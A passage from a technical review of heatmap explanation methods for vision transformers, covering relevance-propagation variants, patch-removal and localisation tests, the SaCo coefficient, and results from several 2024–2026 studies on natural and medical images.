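| Data | Gradient × input | Attention rule only | Normalisation rule only | Both rules |
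|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Emotions in tweets | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Molecules (BACE) | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

Using both rules together gave the best result on all nine datasets in the paper, and most of the gain came from the normalisation rule. This is good evidence that repairing conservation can improve a ranking. A plausible reason is that layer normalisation loses relevance unevenly. Relevance that travels along a residual connection survives, while relevance that goes through the normalised branch almost disappears, so the balance between them is wrong. Rescaling the heatmap would hide a 99% loss from every patch, but it cannot correct this imbalance.

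However, the results on the digits suggest that conservation is not the whole explanation. The total of the gradient-times-input scores was almost anticorrelated with the network's output there, which is about as badly as conservation can fail. The ranking was still nearly as good as with both rules, at 0.942 against 0.948.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations, including the one by Ali and colleagues, used LRP rules only in the attention blocks and had none for the activation functions in the feed-forward network.

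### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues objected to leaving the softmax out of the explanation. AttnLRP sends half of the relevance of each attention product to the values and half to the attention weights. It then passes the second half back through the softmax with the rule

$$R_i=x_i\Big(R'_i-s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is a token's score before the softmax, $s_i$ is its attention weight afterwards, and $R'_i$ is the relevance of that weight. The feed-forward network's activation functions and layer normalisation pass relevance back unchanged.

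In the earlier example, the two patches have values of 1 and 2 and attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is 1.1. Conservative propagation assigns the patches relevance of 0.9 and 0.2, which add up to the output, whereas AttnLRP assigns half of that, 0.45 and 0.10, to the values and the same amounts to the attention weights. If the scores before the softmax are 2.2 and 0, the softmax rule turns the weights' relevance into about −0.10 and 0.

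The negative number makes sense because patch 1 has a value of 1, below the weighted average of 1.1, so more attention to it would lower the output. But only 0.45 of the original 1.1 is left, because the softmax's hidden bias absorbs the other 0.65. Achtibat and colleagues count this relevance as preserved, since the bias holds it, but the heatmap doesn't show the bias, so the heatmap's total leaves out the 0.65.

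The rule can also depend on numbers that have no effect on the network. Adding 5 to both scores does not change the attention weights, but it changes the relevances of the scores from −0.10 and 0 to about −0.32 and 0.23. Their total stays the same.

The experiments included ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Achtibat and colleagues removed patches from most to least relevant and in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two curves. A random heatmap scored 0.01.

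| Method | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 |
| Conservative propagation, γ-rule | 6.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| Generic attention method | 2.60 |
| Conservative propagation, ε-rule | 2.53 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM on attention heads | 0.27 |

KernelSHAP estimates each region's contribution by removing many combinations of regions, so it needs far more computation. The Grad-CAM in this comparison is again the weak attention-based version, so its score is poor evidence of how well Grad-CAM works on patch tokens.

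The two rows for conservative propagation treat attention and normalisation in the same way and differ only in the rule for linear layers. Changing that rule from ε to γ raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, while AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax added only 0.13. As in the two-input neuron example, the γ-rule moves relevance between inputs without changing the total. This reduced the noise that Achtibat and colleagues saw in the heatmaps of vision transformers. They list the need to adjust γ for these networks as a limitation.

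The softmax rule made a bigger difference in language models. On film reviews, LLaMa 2-7b scored 2.50 with AttnLRP and 1.72 with conservative propagation. On predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, the scores were 10.93 and 7.85. These models had no visible noise problem, so Achtibat and colleagues used the ε-rule for both methods.

AttnLRP also scores neurons inside the network. In a small language model that completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", AttnLRP identified a neuron that responded to text about cold places. When Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store instead. Because they changed both neurons at once, this example doesn't show how much the first one mattered.

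### Gradients and positions

*LibraGrad* (2024) corrects the gradients themselves by cutting or rescaling some of their backward paths through the network. Any gradient-based method, including Grad-CAM, can then use the corrected gradients. In one test on MLP-Mixer-L, which processes patches like a ViT but has no attention, the correction raised the patch-removal score of gradient times input from 61.8 to 79.3. The rules by Ali and colleagues scored 67.3, and random maps scored 49.8.

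Grad-CAM gained much less from LibraGrad's correction. One variant rose from 64.1 to 67.8, and HiResCAM rose from 56.1 to 56.7. Small gains are expected if the imbalance builds up over many layers, because Grad-CAM uses gradients that have passed through only a few. LibraGrad is therefore more useful for attributing a prediction to pixels than for correcting a heatmap computed near the output.

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) found that earlier LRP methods lose relevance at the input end of the network. Part of the relevance that reaches an input token belongs to its position embedding. Earlier methods ignored this part, which broke conservation and lost information about position. If a token entry of 4 is the sum of 3 from the patch and 1 from the position embedding, the basic rule assigns a quarter of that entry's relevance to the position.

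It is less clear how to draw that quarter on a heatmap. Adding it to the patch makes the total correct, but a viewer will probably take the colour as evidence about the patch's contents. A corner could then be bright because the network used its position, even if its pixels were irrelevant.

### Correct totals and useful maps

Many current vision transformers merge patches or limit attention to local windows, and each new operation used to need its own LRP rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to the basic tensor operations that software uses to build any network. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) reduce the attention designs they studied to four kinds of operation, each with one rule: linear maps, products of two computed arrays, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement. They use the γ-rule for linear layers and treat attention weights as constants,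 as Ali and colleagues did.

HiLRP can explain some networks on which Grad-CAM fails. In EfficientViT, which replaces softmax attention with a linear version, the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell on the object less often than a random point would have. HiLRP's brightest point fell on the object in 97% of cases. Grad-CAM worked well on other designs, including Swin and MobileViT, so the problem is limited to particular vision transformer architectures.

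In the most direct test of whether conservation puts relevance in the right place, Nishankar and colleagues also compared AttnLRP's treatment of attention with the conservative one. AttnLRP's treatment located objects better on ViT-B, even though it kept only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for the conservative one. They still chose the conservative treatment because they wanted scores that divide up the prediction.

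They saw a more extreme case when they extended AttnLRP to networks with operations it has no rules for. In five such networks, the total relevance fell to exactly zero in the deep layers or grew to several times the correct value. The heatmaps still located objects well, since scores that add up to zero can have a clear maximum in the right place. A programming mistake can cause the same collapse without an error message. If the software misses a single normalisation layer when it installs the LRP rules, each token's relevance adds up to zero after passing through that layer.

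Nishankar and colleagues conclude that localisation tests can't detect an invalid explanation. That is true if an explanation must divide up the prediction. But if the aim is only to find which regions mattered most, the same results suggest that a correct total is neither necessary nor sufficient. Localisation tests measure plausibility, so they can't show which map was more faithful. The stronger evidence comes from the patch-removal tests by Achtibat and colleagues, in which the γ-rule more than doubled the score without changing how much relevance each linear layer passed on.

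Conservation matters more when the scores are read as amounts. A user can say that a region contributed 3 points to a logit of 10 only if the heatmap adds up to 10. Even then, the heatmap may assign those 3 points to the wrong region. In brain scans where Siegel and colleagues knew which region carried the signal, LRP also highlighted regions that did not carry it.

### Gating attention with learned features

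A method that isn't designed to conserve relevance can also place it better. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) adjusts the generic attention method using information from sparse autoencoders. Ideally, each feature an autoencoder finds in a token represents something recognisable, such as fur or printed text.

For each patch, Šula multiplied the activation of every feature by the gradient of the class score with respect to that feature, and added up the products. Patches with unusually high sums get a gate above 1, and those with unusually low sums get a gate below 1. The generic method first weights the attention from other tokens to the patch by its gradient, and the gate then multiplies the result. With one common setting, the gate can increase a patch's weight tenfold or reduce it to a tenth.

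Šula tested the gates on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ImageNet photographs. A control used the same features but shuffled the links between each feature and its direction in the network, which kept the statistics but removed the meaning. The table shows the correlation between the scores and the effect of replacing groups of patches.

| Images | Generic method | With gates | With shuffled gates |
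|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| Endoscopy | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| ImageNet | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |

The shuffled gates gave almost no improvement on the medical images and made the ImageNet maps worse, so the gain depended on which patches the gates changed. Feature activations alone helped only modestly, and gradients alone mostly didn't help. Šula chose the settings on separate validation images, so the improvement is less likely to have come from tuning.

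Individual examples show that the gates can help or do harm. In photographs of academic gowns, a feature that responded to faces reduced the scores of the wearer's face and left more of the heatmap on the clothing. A fur feature raised the scores of some dogs' coats but lowered the score of a giant panda's fur, which helped identify the animal. In photographs of vultures and eagles, a feather feature lowered the scores of the birds themselves.

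## Removing image patches to test transformer heatmaps

Many of the scores in the comparisons above came from removing parts of an image and recording how the network's output changed. These tests measure faithfulness more directly than a visual check because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of which parts of the image should matter. But the result can depend heavily on what replaces a removed patch.

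### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test starts with the whole image and removes patches in order of their heatmap score, highest first. After each step, the tester runs the network again and records its confidence in the class. If the heatmap ranks the patches well, confidence falls early. An insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the patches in the same order, so a good ranking makes confidence rise early. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised both tests in 2018.

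The usual summary is the area under the curve, whose horizontal axis is the fraction of patches removed or restored. A lower area is better for deletion, and a higher area is better for insertion.

Suppose an image has four patches, A to D, which add 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 to the network's confidence. The full image then gets 0.9 and a blank one gets 0. Three heatmaps that rank the patches differently give these results:

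| Order | Confidence during deletion | Deletion area | Confidence during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.24 | 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.66 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.29 | 0, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.61 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0.66 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.24 |

For the first deletion area, the averages of neighbouring values are 0.65, 0.25, 0.05 and 0, with a mean of 0.24. A random order would average 0.45 in both tests.

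If both tests use the same filler for missing patches, the insertion curve is the reverse of the curve for removing patches from least to most important. The insertion area minus the deletion area therefore equals the removal score used by Brocki and colleagues and by Achtibat and colleagues. This score averages zero for random orders. A negative score means that removing the supposedly unimportant patches first lowered the model's output more than removing the important ones first.

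The order of removal in a "deletion" test varies between papers. *DAVE* (2026) removes pixels from least to most important, so in its test a good heatmap keeps the curve high.

### What replaces a removed patch

An ordinary image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the tester has to fill each removed patch with, for example, black, grey or a blur. An image full of black squares is unlike anything in the training data. The network's confidence may fall because the evidence is gone or because the image is unfamiliar, and the confidence curve looks the same in both cases.

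*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) named this effect "missingness bias". In examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), a ResNet-50 assigned partly masked photographs to plausible but wrong categories, while vision transformers that discarded the masked patches still classified them correctly. According to *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024), the shift away from normal images often lets poor heatmaps outscore better ones. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) reports that on ImageNet with a ResNet-18, most methods did no better than a random mask on the deletion test.

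One reply is to retrain the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with blacked-out pixels, a drop in accuracy means that the removed pixels held information the rest of the image lacks. The method takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every combination of heatmap method and fraction of pixels removed.

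Retraining also changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR scores a series of new networks, so it reveals more about which features of the dataset are informative than about the network being explained. Suppose a network recognises dogs only by their ears, and a heatmap correctly highlights the ears. Once the ears are removed, a new network can learn to use the tail, so accuracy stays high and the correct heatmap gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are fully redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

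ROAR also seems to give smooth maps better scores, which matters for Grad-CAM because its maps are enlarged from a coarse grid and are therefore always smooth. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did slightly better under ROAR than the proposed method, but smoothing the proposed method's maps brought its performance close to Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) argues more generally that such processing can improve a map's score without adding any information about the network.

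A second reply is to fill the gaps more realistically. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) estimate each missing pixel from its neighbours and add a little noise. With this filler, retraining hardly changed the ranking of heatmap methods. The rank correlation with and without retraining was 0.84 when they removed the most relevant pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least relevant first. They therefore skip retraining and call the method ROAD, for "remove and debias".

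A realistic filler can restore some of the evidence it was meant to remove. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested heatmaps on wafer maps, which are small grids that show the defective chips on a silicon wafer. With zeros as the filler, attention rollout on a small vision transformer had a deletion area of 0.221, far better than the 0.486 for Grad-CAM on a ResNet (lower is better). With a Gaussian blur, the order reversed, as rollout's area rose to 0.693 and the ResNet's only to 0.559. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of defects leaves enough of it for the network to recognise. Zero already stands for the background in wafer maps, so it is a more natural filler there than black is in a photograph.

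Jia and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to the vision transformer and got a deletion area of 0.492, about the same as the 0.480 for a random order. They attribute this to a mismatch between Grad-CAM and the architecture. But they computed the map at the last encoder layer, and the example they show is blank, as expected if the patch tokens there had no gradient. A blank map can't rank patches for removal, so the result is better evidence about the choice of layer than about Grad-CAM on transformers.

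Transformers allow a third reply, which is to remove patches without filling the gap. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score that compares token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, and let $K$ be the set of tokens to keep. Attention masking computes the weights as

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k\in K}\exp(s_{ik})}\ \text{ if } j\in K,\qquad a_{ij}=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The removed patches get no attention, and the remaining weights still add up to one. If the tester excludes the patches this way in every block, the output is the same as if their tokens had never entered the network. A network trained only on complete images may still respond oddly to the gaps, but it doesn't process a black square as part of the scene.

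### Seven methods on breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues compared fillers directly. Their network classified MRI scans of a single breast as no lesion, benign or malignant. A vision transformer from the DINOv3 family processed each slice of a scan, and a second transformer combined the slices. The dataset had 1,022 scans, with 116 in the test set.

They tested last-layer attention, attention rollout, Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and GMAR, a form of rollout that weights the attention heads by their gradients. They removed 5% of the patches at a time, either by replacing them with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan, or by attention masking. The black and white values were well outside the range of the real scans. The table shows deletion areas, where lower is better, for the methods that explain one chosen class.

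| Method | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random order. All the scores were close to one third, the average confidence over three classes when the output no longer depends on the image. A few black patches were probably enough to ruin the prediction wherever they fell. With attention masking, a random order did much worse and the methods' scores differed clearly. The 95% confidence interval was 0.314 to 0.358 for Grad-CAM and 0.390 to 0.444 for HiResCAM.

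In tests by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout took the first two places with all four fillers, and what changed most was the size of their lead. These results support a narrower version of the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the filler. GMAR's position is uncertain because the paper gives its deletion area with attention masking as 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another.

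The insertion test gave a similar ranking, with 0.637 for Grad-CAM, 0.621 for gradient attention rollout, 0.583 for HiResCAM and 0.505 for a random patch order. Over the first 30% of deletions, gradient attention rollout was slightly ahead of Grad-CAM, at 0.110 against 0.117. The two methods produced noticeably different maps for scans without a lesion, so nearly equal scores don't mean two heatmaps agree.

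HiResCAM's weaker result doesn't contradict its guarantee, which does not cover a network like this one.

### Where Grad-CAM's advantage came from

Last-layer attention and attention rollout give the same map for every class, whereas a deletion test measures confidence in one class. Methods that use the gradient of that class therefore have an advantage. To separate this advantage from the quality of the methods, Poolpol and colleagues made a class-independent version of each gradient method by averaging its maps over the three classes. The table shows deletion areas under attention masking.

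| Method | Map for one class | Map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Last-layer attention | none | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | none | 0.413 |

With averaging, Grad-CAM fell from joint first to worse than plain attention. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from having class information rather than from how they build the map.

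That explanation is plausible, but the averaged versions also use absolute gradients where the originals use a ReLU, so they count evidence against a class the same as evidence for it. This may account for some of Grad-CAM's poorer results. An average that kept the ReLU would have separated the two explanations.

HiResCAM hardly changed, possibly because it keeps the CLS token's attention to each patch as a factor in the gradients. Its map therefore still contains something like an attention map after the class information is gone. Grad-CAM averages this factor away, so its map depends much more on the class.

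The study covers one task and one architecture, and the classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. It did better at separating malignant scans from the rest, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a heatmap should be faithful to a network whether or not the network is accurate. This is correct in principle, but an inaccurate network may use weaker and more scattered evidence than an accurate one, and a different heatmap method may be best at finding it.

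### Four transformers on blood cells and ultrasound

The breast MRI result partly agrees with an earlier, smaller comparison. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, fine-tuned four transformers on blood cell photographs in eight classes and breast ultrasound images in three. They tested Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout on 520 cell images and 117 ultrasound images. Each table entry lists Grad-CAM's area first and gradient attention rollout's second.

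| Network | Cells, deletion | Cells, insertion | Ultrasound, deletion | Ultrasound, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.62 |
| DINO | 0.27 / 0.36 | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.62 |
| Swin | 0.82 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.69 / 0.50 |

In Barekatain and Glocker's deletion results, where lower scores are better, Grad-CAM did worse for ViT and Swin on both datasets. It was clearly better only for DeiT and DINO. These results contradict the paper's claim that Grad-CAM consistently did better across all architectures.

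For ViT and Swin on blood cells, Grad-CAM's deletion area was much higher than its insertion area. If both tests used the same filler, these maps ranked the patches worse than chance would. The choice of layer might be responsible, since Wall and colleagues saw nearly inverted Grad-CAM maps at some layers of a ViT, but Barekatain and Glocker don't say which layer they used. By the same comparison, gradient attention rollout was close to chance on ultrasound for ViT, DeiT and DINO. Both comparisons with chance are uncertain because Barekatain and Glocker describe the starting image for insertion only as "blank or blurred", so the fillers may have differed.

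They also conclude that DINO is the easiest of the four networks to explain. But one network may stay confident when most of an image is missing while another loses confidence early, which shifts the whole curve regardless of the heatmap. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) warns that curves from networks with different calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) can't be compared directly, and normalises the areas first. *Saliency-R1* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for a vision-language model, using the scores of the blank and original images as reference points. Without such a correction, Swin's deletion area of 0.82 and DINO's 0.27 may partly reflect how the networks respond to masked images in general.

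### The SaCo coefficient

Deletion and insertion areas depend only on the order of the scores. A heatmap that scores the four example patches 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 gets the same areas as one that scores them 0.9, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, wanted a test that used the sizes of the scores as well as their ranking. They also objected that ordinary deletion removes patches cumulatively, so the image is already badly damaged by the time it reaches the low-ranked patches. In one example, removing the top 30% of pixels cut the network's confidence by more than 0.9 for all three heatmaps they tried, one of which was random. The rest of each curve was almost flat, so it gave no information about the other 70%.

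Their coefficient, SaCo, removes each group of pixels from an otherwise complete image. The tester sorts the pixels by score, divides them into $K$ groups of equal size, and replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value. Let $s(G_i)$ be the total score of group $i$, with group 1 the highest. Every pair of groups with $i<j$ gets a weight

$$w_{ij}=\begin{cases} s(G_i)-s(G_j) & \text{if removing } G_i \text{ lowers confidence at least as much as removing } G_j,\\ -\big(s(G_i)-s(G_j)\big) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

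and the coefficient is

$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}|w_{ij}|}.$$

$F$ runs from −1 to 1, and random heatmaps get an average of zero. Suppose a heatmap gives the example patches A to D scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, which wrongly puts B above A. That pair counts −0.3 and the other five add up to 1.7, so $F$ = 1.4/2.0 = 0.7. If the scores for A and B were 0.44 and 0.46, the pair would count only −0.02 and $F$ would be 0.98. Both heatmaps rank the patches in the same order, so a deletion test can't distinguish them.

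SaCo still doesn't show that scores measure how much each part of the image contributes. It uses the size of the difference between two scores, but only the direction of the difference between their effects. Any heatmap with the right order therefore gets a perfect 1, including the one with scores of 0.9, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. That heatmap scores B 45 times lower than A, although B contributes more than half as much as A. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change SaCo either, which Wu and colleagues count as an advantage because most software rescales heatmaps anyway.

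They applied SaCo to ten methods on three vision transformers. These are some of the ImageNet results with ten groups:

| Method | SaCo |
|---|---|
| Generic attention method | 0.456 |
| Relevance with gradients | 0.390 |
| Attention rollout | 0.245 |
| Raw attention | 0.184 |
| Grad-CAM on attention heads | 0.114 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.016 |

Adding gradients to last-layer attention raised the coefficient from 0.184 to 0.378, while combining all layers without gradients raised it only to 0.245. The Grad-CAM in this comparison is again Chefer and colleagues' attention-based baseline, not the token-based version. The values also depend on the number of groups. The generic method scored 0.604 with five groups and 0.365 with twenty.

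On the older measures, random heatmaps did about as well as some of the established methods. A method's rank also depended on the order of removal. Integrated gradients, which adds up pixel gradients along a path from a blank image, ranked best on three measures that remove important pixels first and worst on the one that removes unimportant pixels first.

These results predate AttnLRP and other recent methods, but researchers still use the coefficient. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) applies it to a transformer that estimates a person's pulse waveform from video. It measures the effect of removing a group by the change in the predicted waveform, not the error against the true pulse, so the network's own mistakes don't lower a heatmap's score. The test works without classes because it needs only an output that can change.

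### Natural images in 2026

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) replaced the 196 patches of ImageNet photographs with zeros, one at a time. The score is the area under the curve when the least important patches are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first. Attention rollout scored 0.269, LRP 0.340, an earlier gradient-and-attention method called AGCAM 0.369, and BiCAM, the method the paper proposes, 0.382. BiCAM beat AGCAM because it was better at identifying the patches the network didn't need. AGCAM was slightly better at identifying the most important patches, with an area of 0.161 against 0.165 (lower is better), so it may be the better choice for a reader who looks only at the brightest part of a heatmap.

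Other measures on the same kind of images did not separate the methods. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks with 1,000 photographs. One of their measures, faithfulness correlation, checks whether altering small sets of pixels changes the output more when those sets have higher scores. The average correlation for every method and network was between −0.072 and 0.085, with a standard deviation of about 0.23 across images. The differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57).

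The settings probably explain much of this. Each altered set had 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, which a classifier can easily tolerate. Nishankar and colleagues used the default set size from a widely used software package, but tested only 20 sets per image instead of the default 100 to save computing time. They limit their conclusion to this configuration.

A second measure, the faithfulness estimate, blanks out more and more pixels. Nishankar and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the usual layer of ViT-B/16, the normalised input of the last block, but it scored only 0.013, compared with 0.229 on a ResNet-50. The low score seems to have more to do with the combination of this measure and this network than with Grad-CAM. No method scored above 0.089 on ViT-B/16, including two that mask the image instead of using gradients, and the differences between methods narrowly missed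 significance after correction for testing five measures (p = 0.055).

### Patches that matter in combination

Real networks often respond to combinations of patches, whereas the four-patch example assumed that each patch adds a fixed amount to the output. Suppose instead that confidence is 0.9 whenever A or B is visible and 0 when both are gone, as might happen if each showed one of a dog's ears. A heatmap that ranks the patches A, C, D, B then gets the best possible insertion area, 0.79, because A alone raises confidence to 0.9. Its deletion area is also 0.79, the worst possible, because confidence stays at 0.9 until B is removed in the last step.

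SaCo does no better here. Removing either A or B alone has no effect, so the coefficient treats the only two patches that matter as equivalent to background. Part of the difficulty is that a single score per patch cannot express that either patch is enough on its own.

In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide an image into 64 regions, try many masks of a fixed size, and keep the combinations that best preserve the network's output. Some regions help only in combination, so the best set of ten may differ from the top ten in a ranking built one region at a time.

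On photographs that the transformer CLIP ViT-L/14 classified correctly, ranking regions one at a time by their effect gave an insertion area of 0.843. Starting from a set found by the search raised it to 0.868. The search optimises almost the same quantity that the insertion test measures, so high scores are expected. With a convolutional version of CLIP, the regions that best restored the prediction were not the ones whose removal lowered it most. Starting from the search's set raised the insertion area from 0.668 to 0.685 but worsened the deletion area from 0.046 to 0.072.

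## Comparing heatmaps with annotated regions and with untrained models

The result of a patch-removal test depends on what fills the gaps. Two other common tests avoid this problem because they leave the image whole. In a localisation test, the tester compares the heatmap with a region people have marked, such as the outline of a tumour. In a randomisation test, the tester scrambles the network's weights, computes the heatmap again and checks whether it has changed.

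### Overlap scores

Suppose an image has ten regions, and a radiologist's outline of a tumour covers the first four. A heatmap gives those four regions scores of 5, 3, 0 and 0, and the other six scores of 4, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Four measures of overlap are in common use:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Check whether the highest-scoring region is inside the outline | Hit |
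| Rank accuracy | Take as many top-ranked regions as the outline contains, and find the share inside it | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Mass accuracy | Find the share of the heatmap's total score inside the outline | 8 of 15, or 53% |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Keep the top regions (here three), and divide the area shared with the outline by the area that either covers | 2 of 5, or 0.40 |

The outline covers 40% of the image, so a random ranking would average 40% on both the pointing game and rank accuracy. When the outline is large, a hit is therefore weak evidence that the heatmap is better than chance.

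A high score shows only that a heatmap is plausible. The COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained relied partly on small markers near the edge of the X-ray. A heatmap that highlights such a marker is faithful, but it misses in the pointing game and has no overlap with the diseased part of the lung. A fixed blob over the lungs would often score a hit, but it would be the same for every network, so it couldn't explain any of them.

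Overlap can also be low even when the network uses the right object. Somani (2025) points out in *Rethinking Explainer Trust* that saliency maps emphasise the parts that distinguish a class, such as wings, while a segmentation mask covers the whole object. People also don't agree perfectly on where a region's boundary lies, so some researchers compare heatmaps with a second group of readers. According to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, one such study of chest X-rays found that Grad-CAM located abnormalities better than six other saliency methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the readers.

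### Do larger networks give better-placed heatmaps?

Cedro and Chlebus tested whether larger vision models have better-localised explanations. Their 11 networks had between 7 million and 303 million parameters and included nine ResNets and DenseNets, most trained from scratch, and two pretrained vision transformers. Each network learned three two-class tasks, one on pet photographs, one on chest X-rays of COVID-19 and one on chest X-rays of pneumothorax (air around the lung). They then computed heatmaps with Grad-CAM and four other methods. The table gives Grad-CAM's rank accuracy next to the average share of the image inside the outline, which is roughly what a random map would score.

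| Task | Share inside outline | Nine convolutional networks | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 29.7% | 35.7–45.8% | 31.3% | 31.5% |
| COVID-19 | 18.1% | 21.9–34.9% | 19.5% | 20.3% |
| Pneumothorax | 1.4% | 0.9–2.4% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

On the pets and COVID-19 datasets, the transformers classified almost perfectly, but their Grad-CAM maps were barely better than chance. The convolutional networks' maps were better. However, the comparison isn't controlled, because both transformers were pretrained and most of the convolutional networks were not.

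The layer may also be at fault, since the patch tokens appear to have no gradient at the module that Cedro and Chlebus name. Their second measure, Dual-Polarity Precision, equals half the mass accuracy for a map without negative scores, so a blank map would get 0. ViT-B/16 got 0.155 on pets, so its maps can't all have been blank. This may be because the software included the CLS token when it averaged the gradients. The channel weights would then not be zero, but the map would still come from patch tokens that have no effect on the output.

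Grad-CAM's Dual-Polarity Precision is 0.155, only slightly above what a map with the same positive value everywhere would get. That map would score half the fraction of the image inside the outline, or about 0.149. Cedro and Chlebus compare Grad-CAM's score with a baseline of 0, which makes it look like a success.

Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the pneumothorax scores may be low because the networks used cues outside the outlines, or because the outlines are too small for a fair test. For images of this size, a ResNet's last feature maps have 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers about 2% of the image, which is more than the average outline covers.

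Their main conclusion is that larger networks do not reliably give better-localised explanations. Across all five methods, they made 90 comparisons between networks of different sizes in the same family. The differences were statistically significant in 42 comparisons, and the largest network came first in only 11 of those. Pretraining had no consistent effect either. Out of 60 comparisons, it gave a significant improvement in 15, and the network trained from scratch did as well or better in another 15. These results don't depend on Grad-CAM alone, so they are more reliable than the comparison between convolutional networks and transformers.

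### Four ways to prepare a vision transformer

*Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) found that pretraining made more difference. It compared ViT-B/16 models trained from four starting points: random weights, pretraining on labelled photographs, and pretraining without labels using either DINO or a masked autoencoder (MAE). An MAE learns by reconstructing hidden patches.

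The medical tasks were to detect colon polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus and bone abnormalities. For each task, medical experts drew boxes around the disease in 50 images. To compute IoU, Chung and colleagues drew the smallest box containing the top 5% of pixels in each heatmap and compared it with the experts' box. The table shows averages over the four tasks, with the pointing game first and IoU second. "Relevance with gradients" is Chefer and colleagues' method based on relevance propagation.

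| Starting point | Grad-CAM | Raw attention | Relevance with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.47 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.43 / 0.23 |
| Labelled photographs | 0.44 / 0.27 | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.67 / 0.45 |
| DINO | 0.59 / 0.27 | 0.77 / 0.36 | 0.76 / 0.43 |
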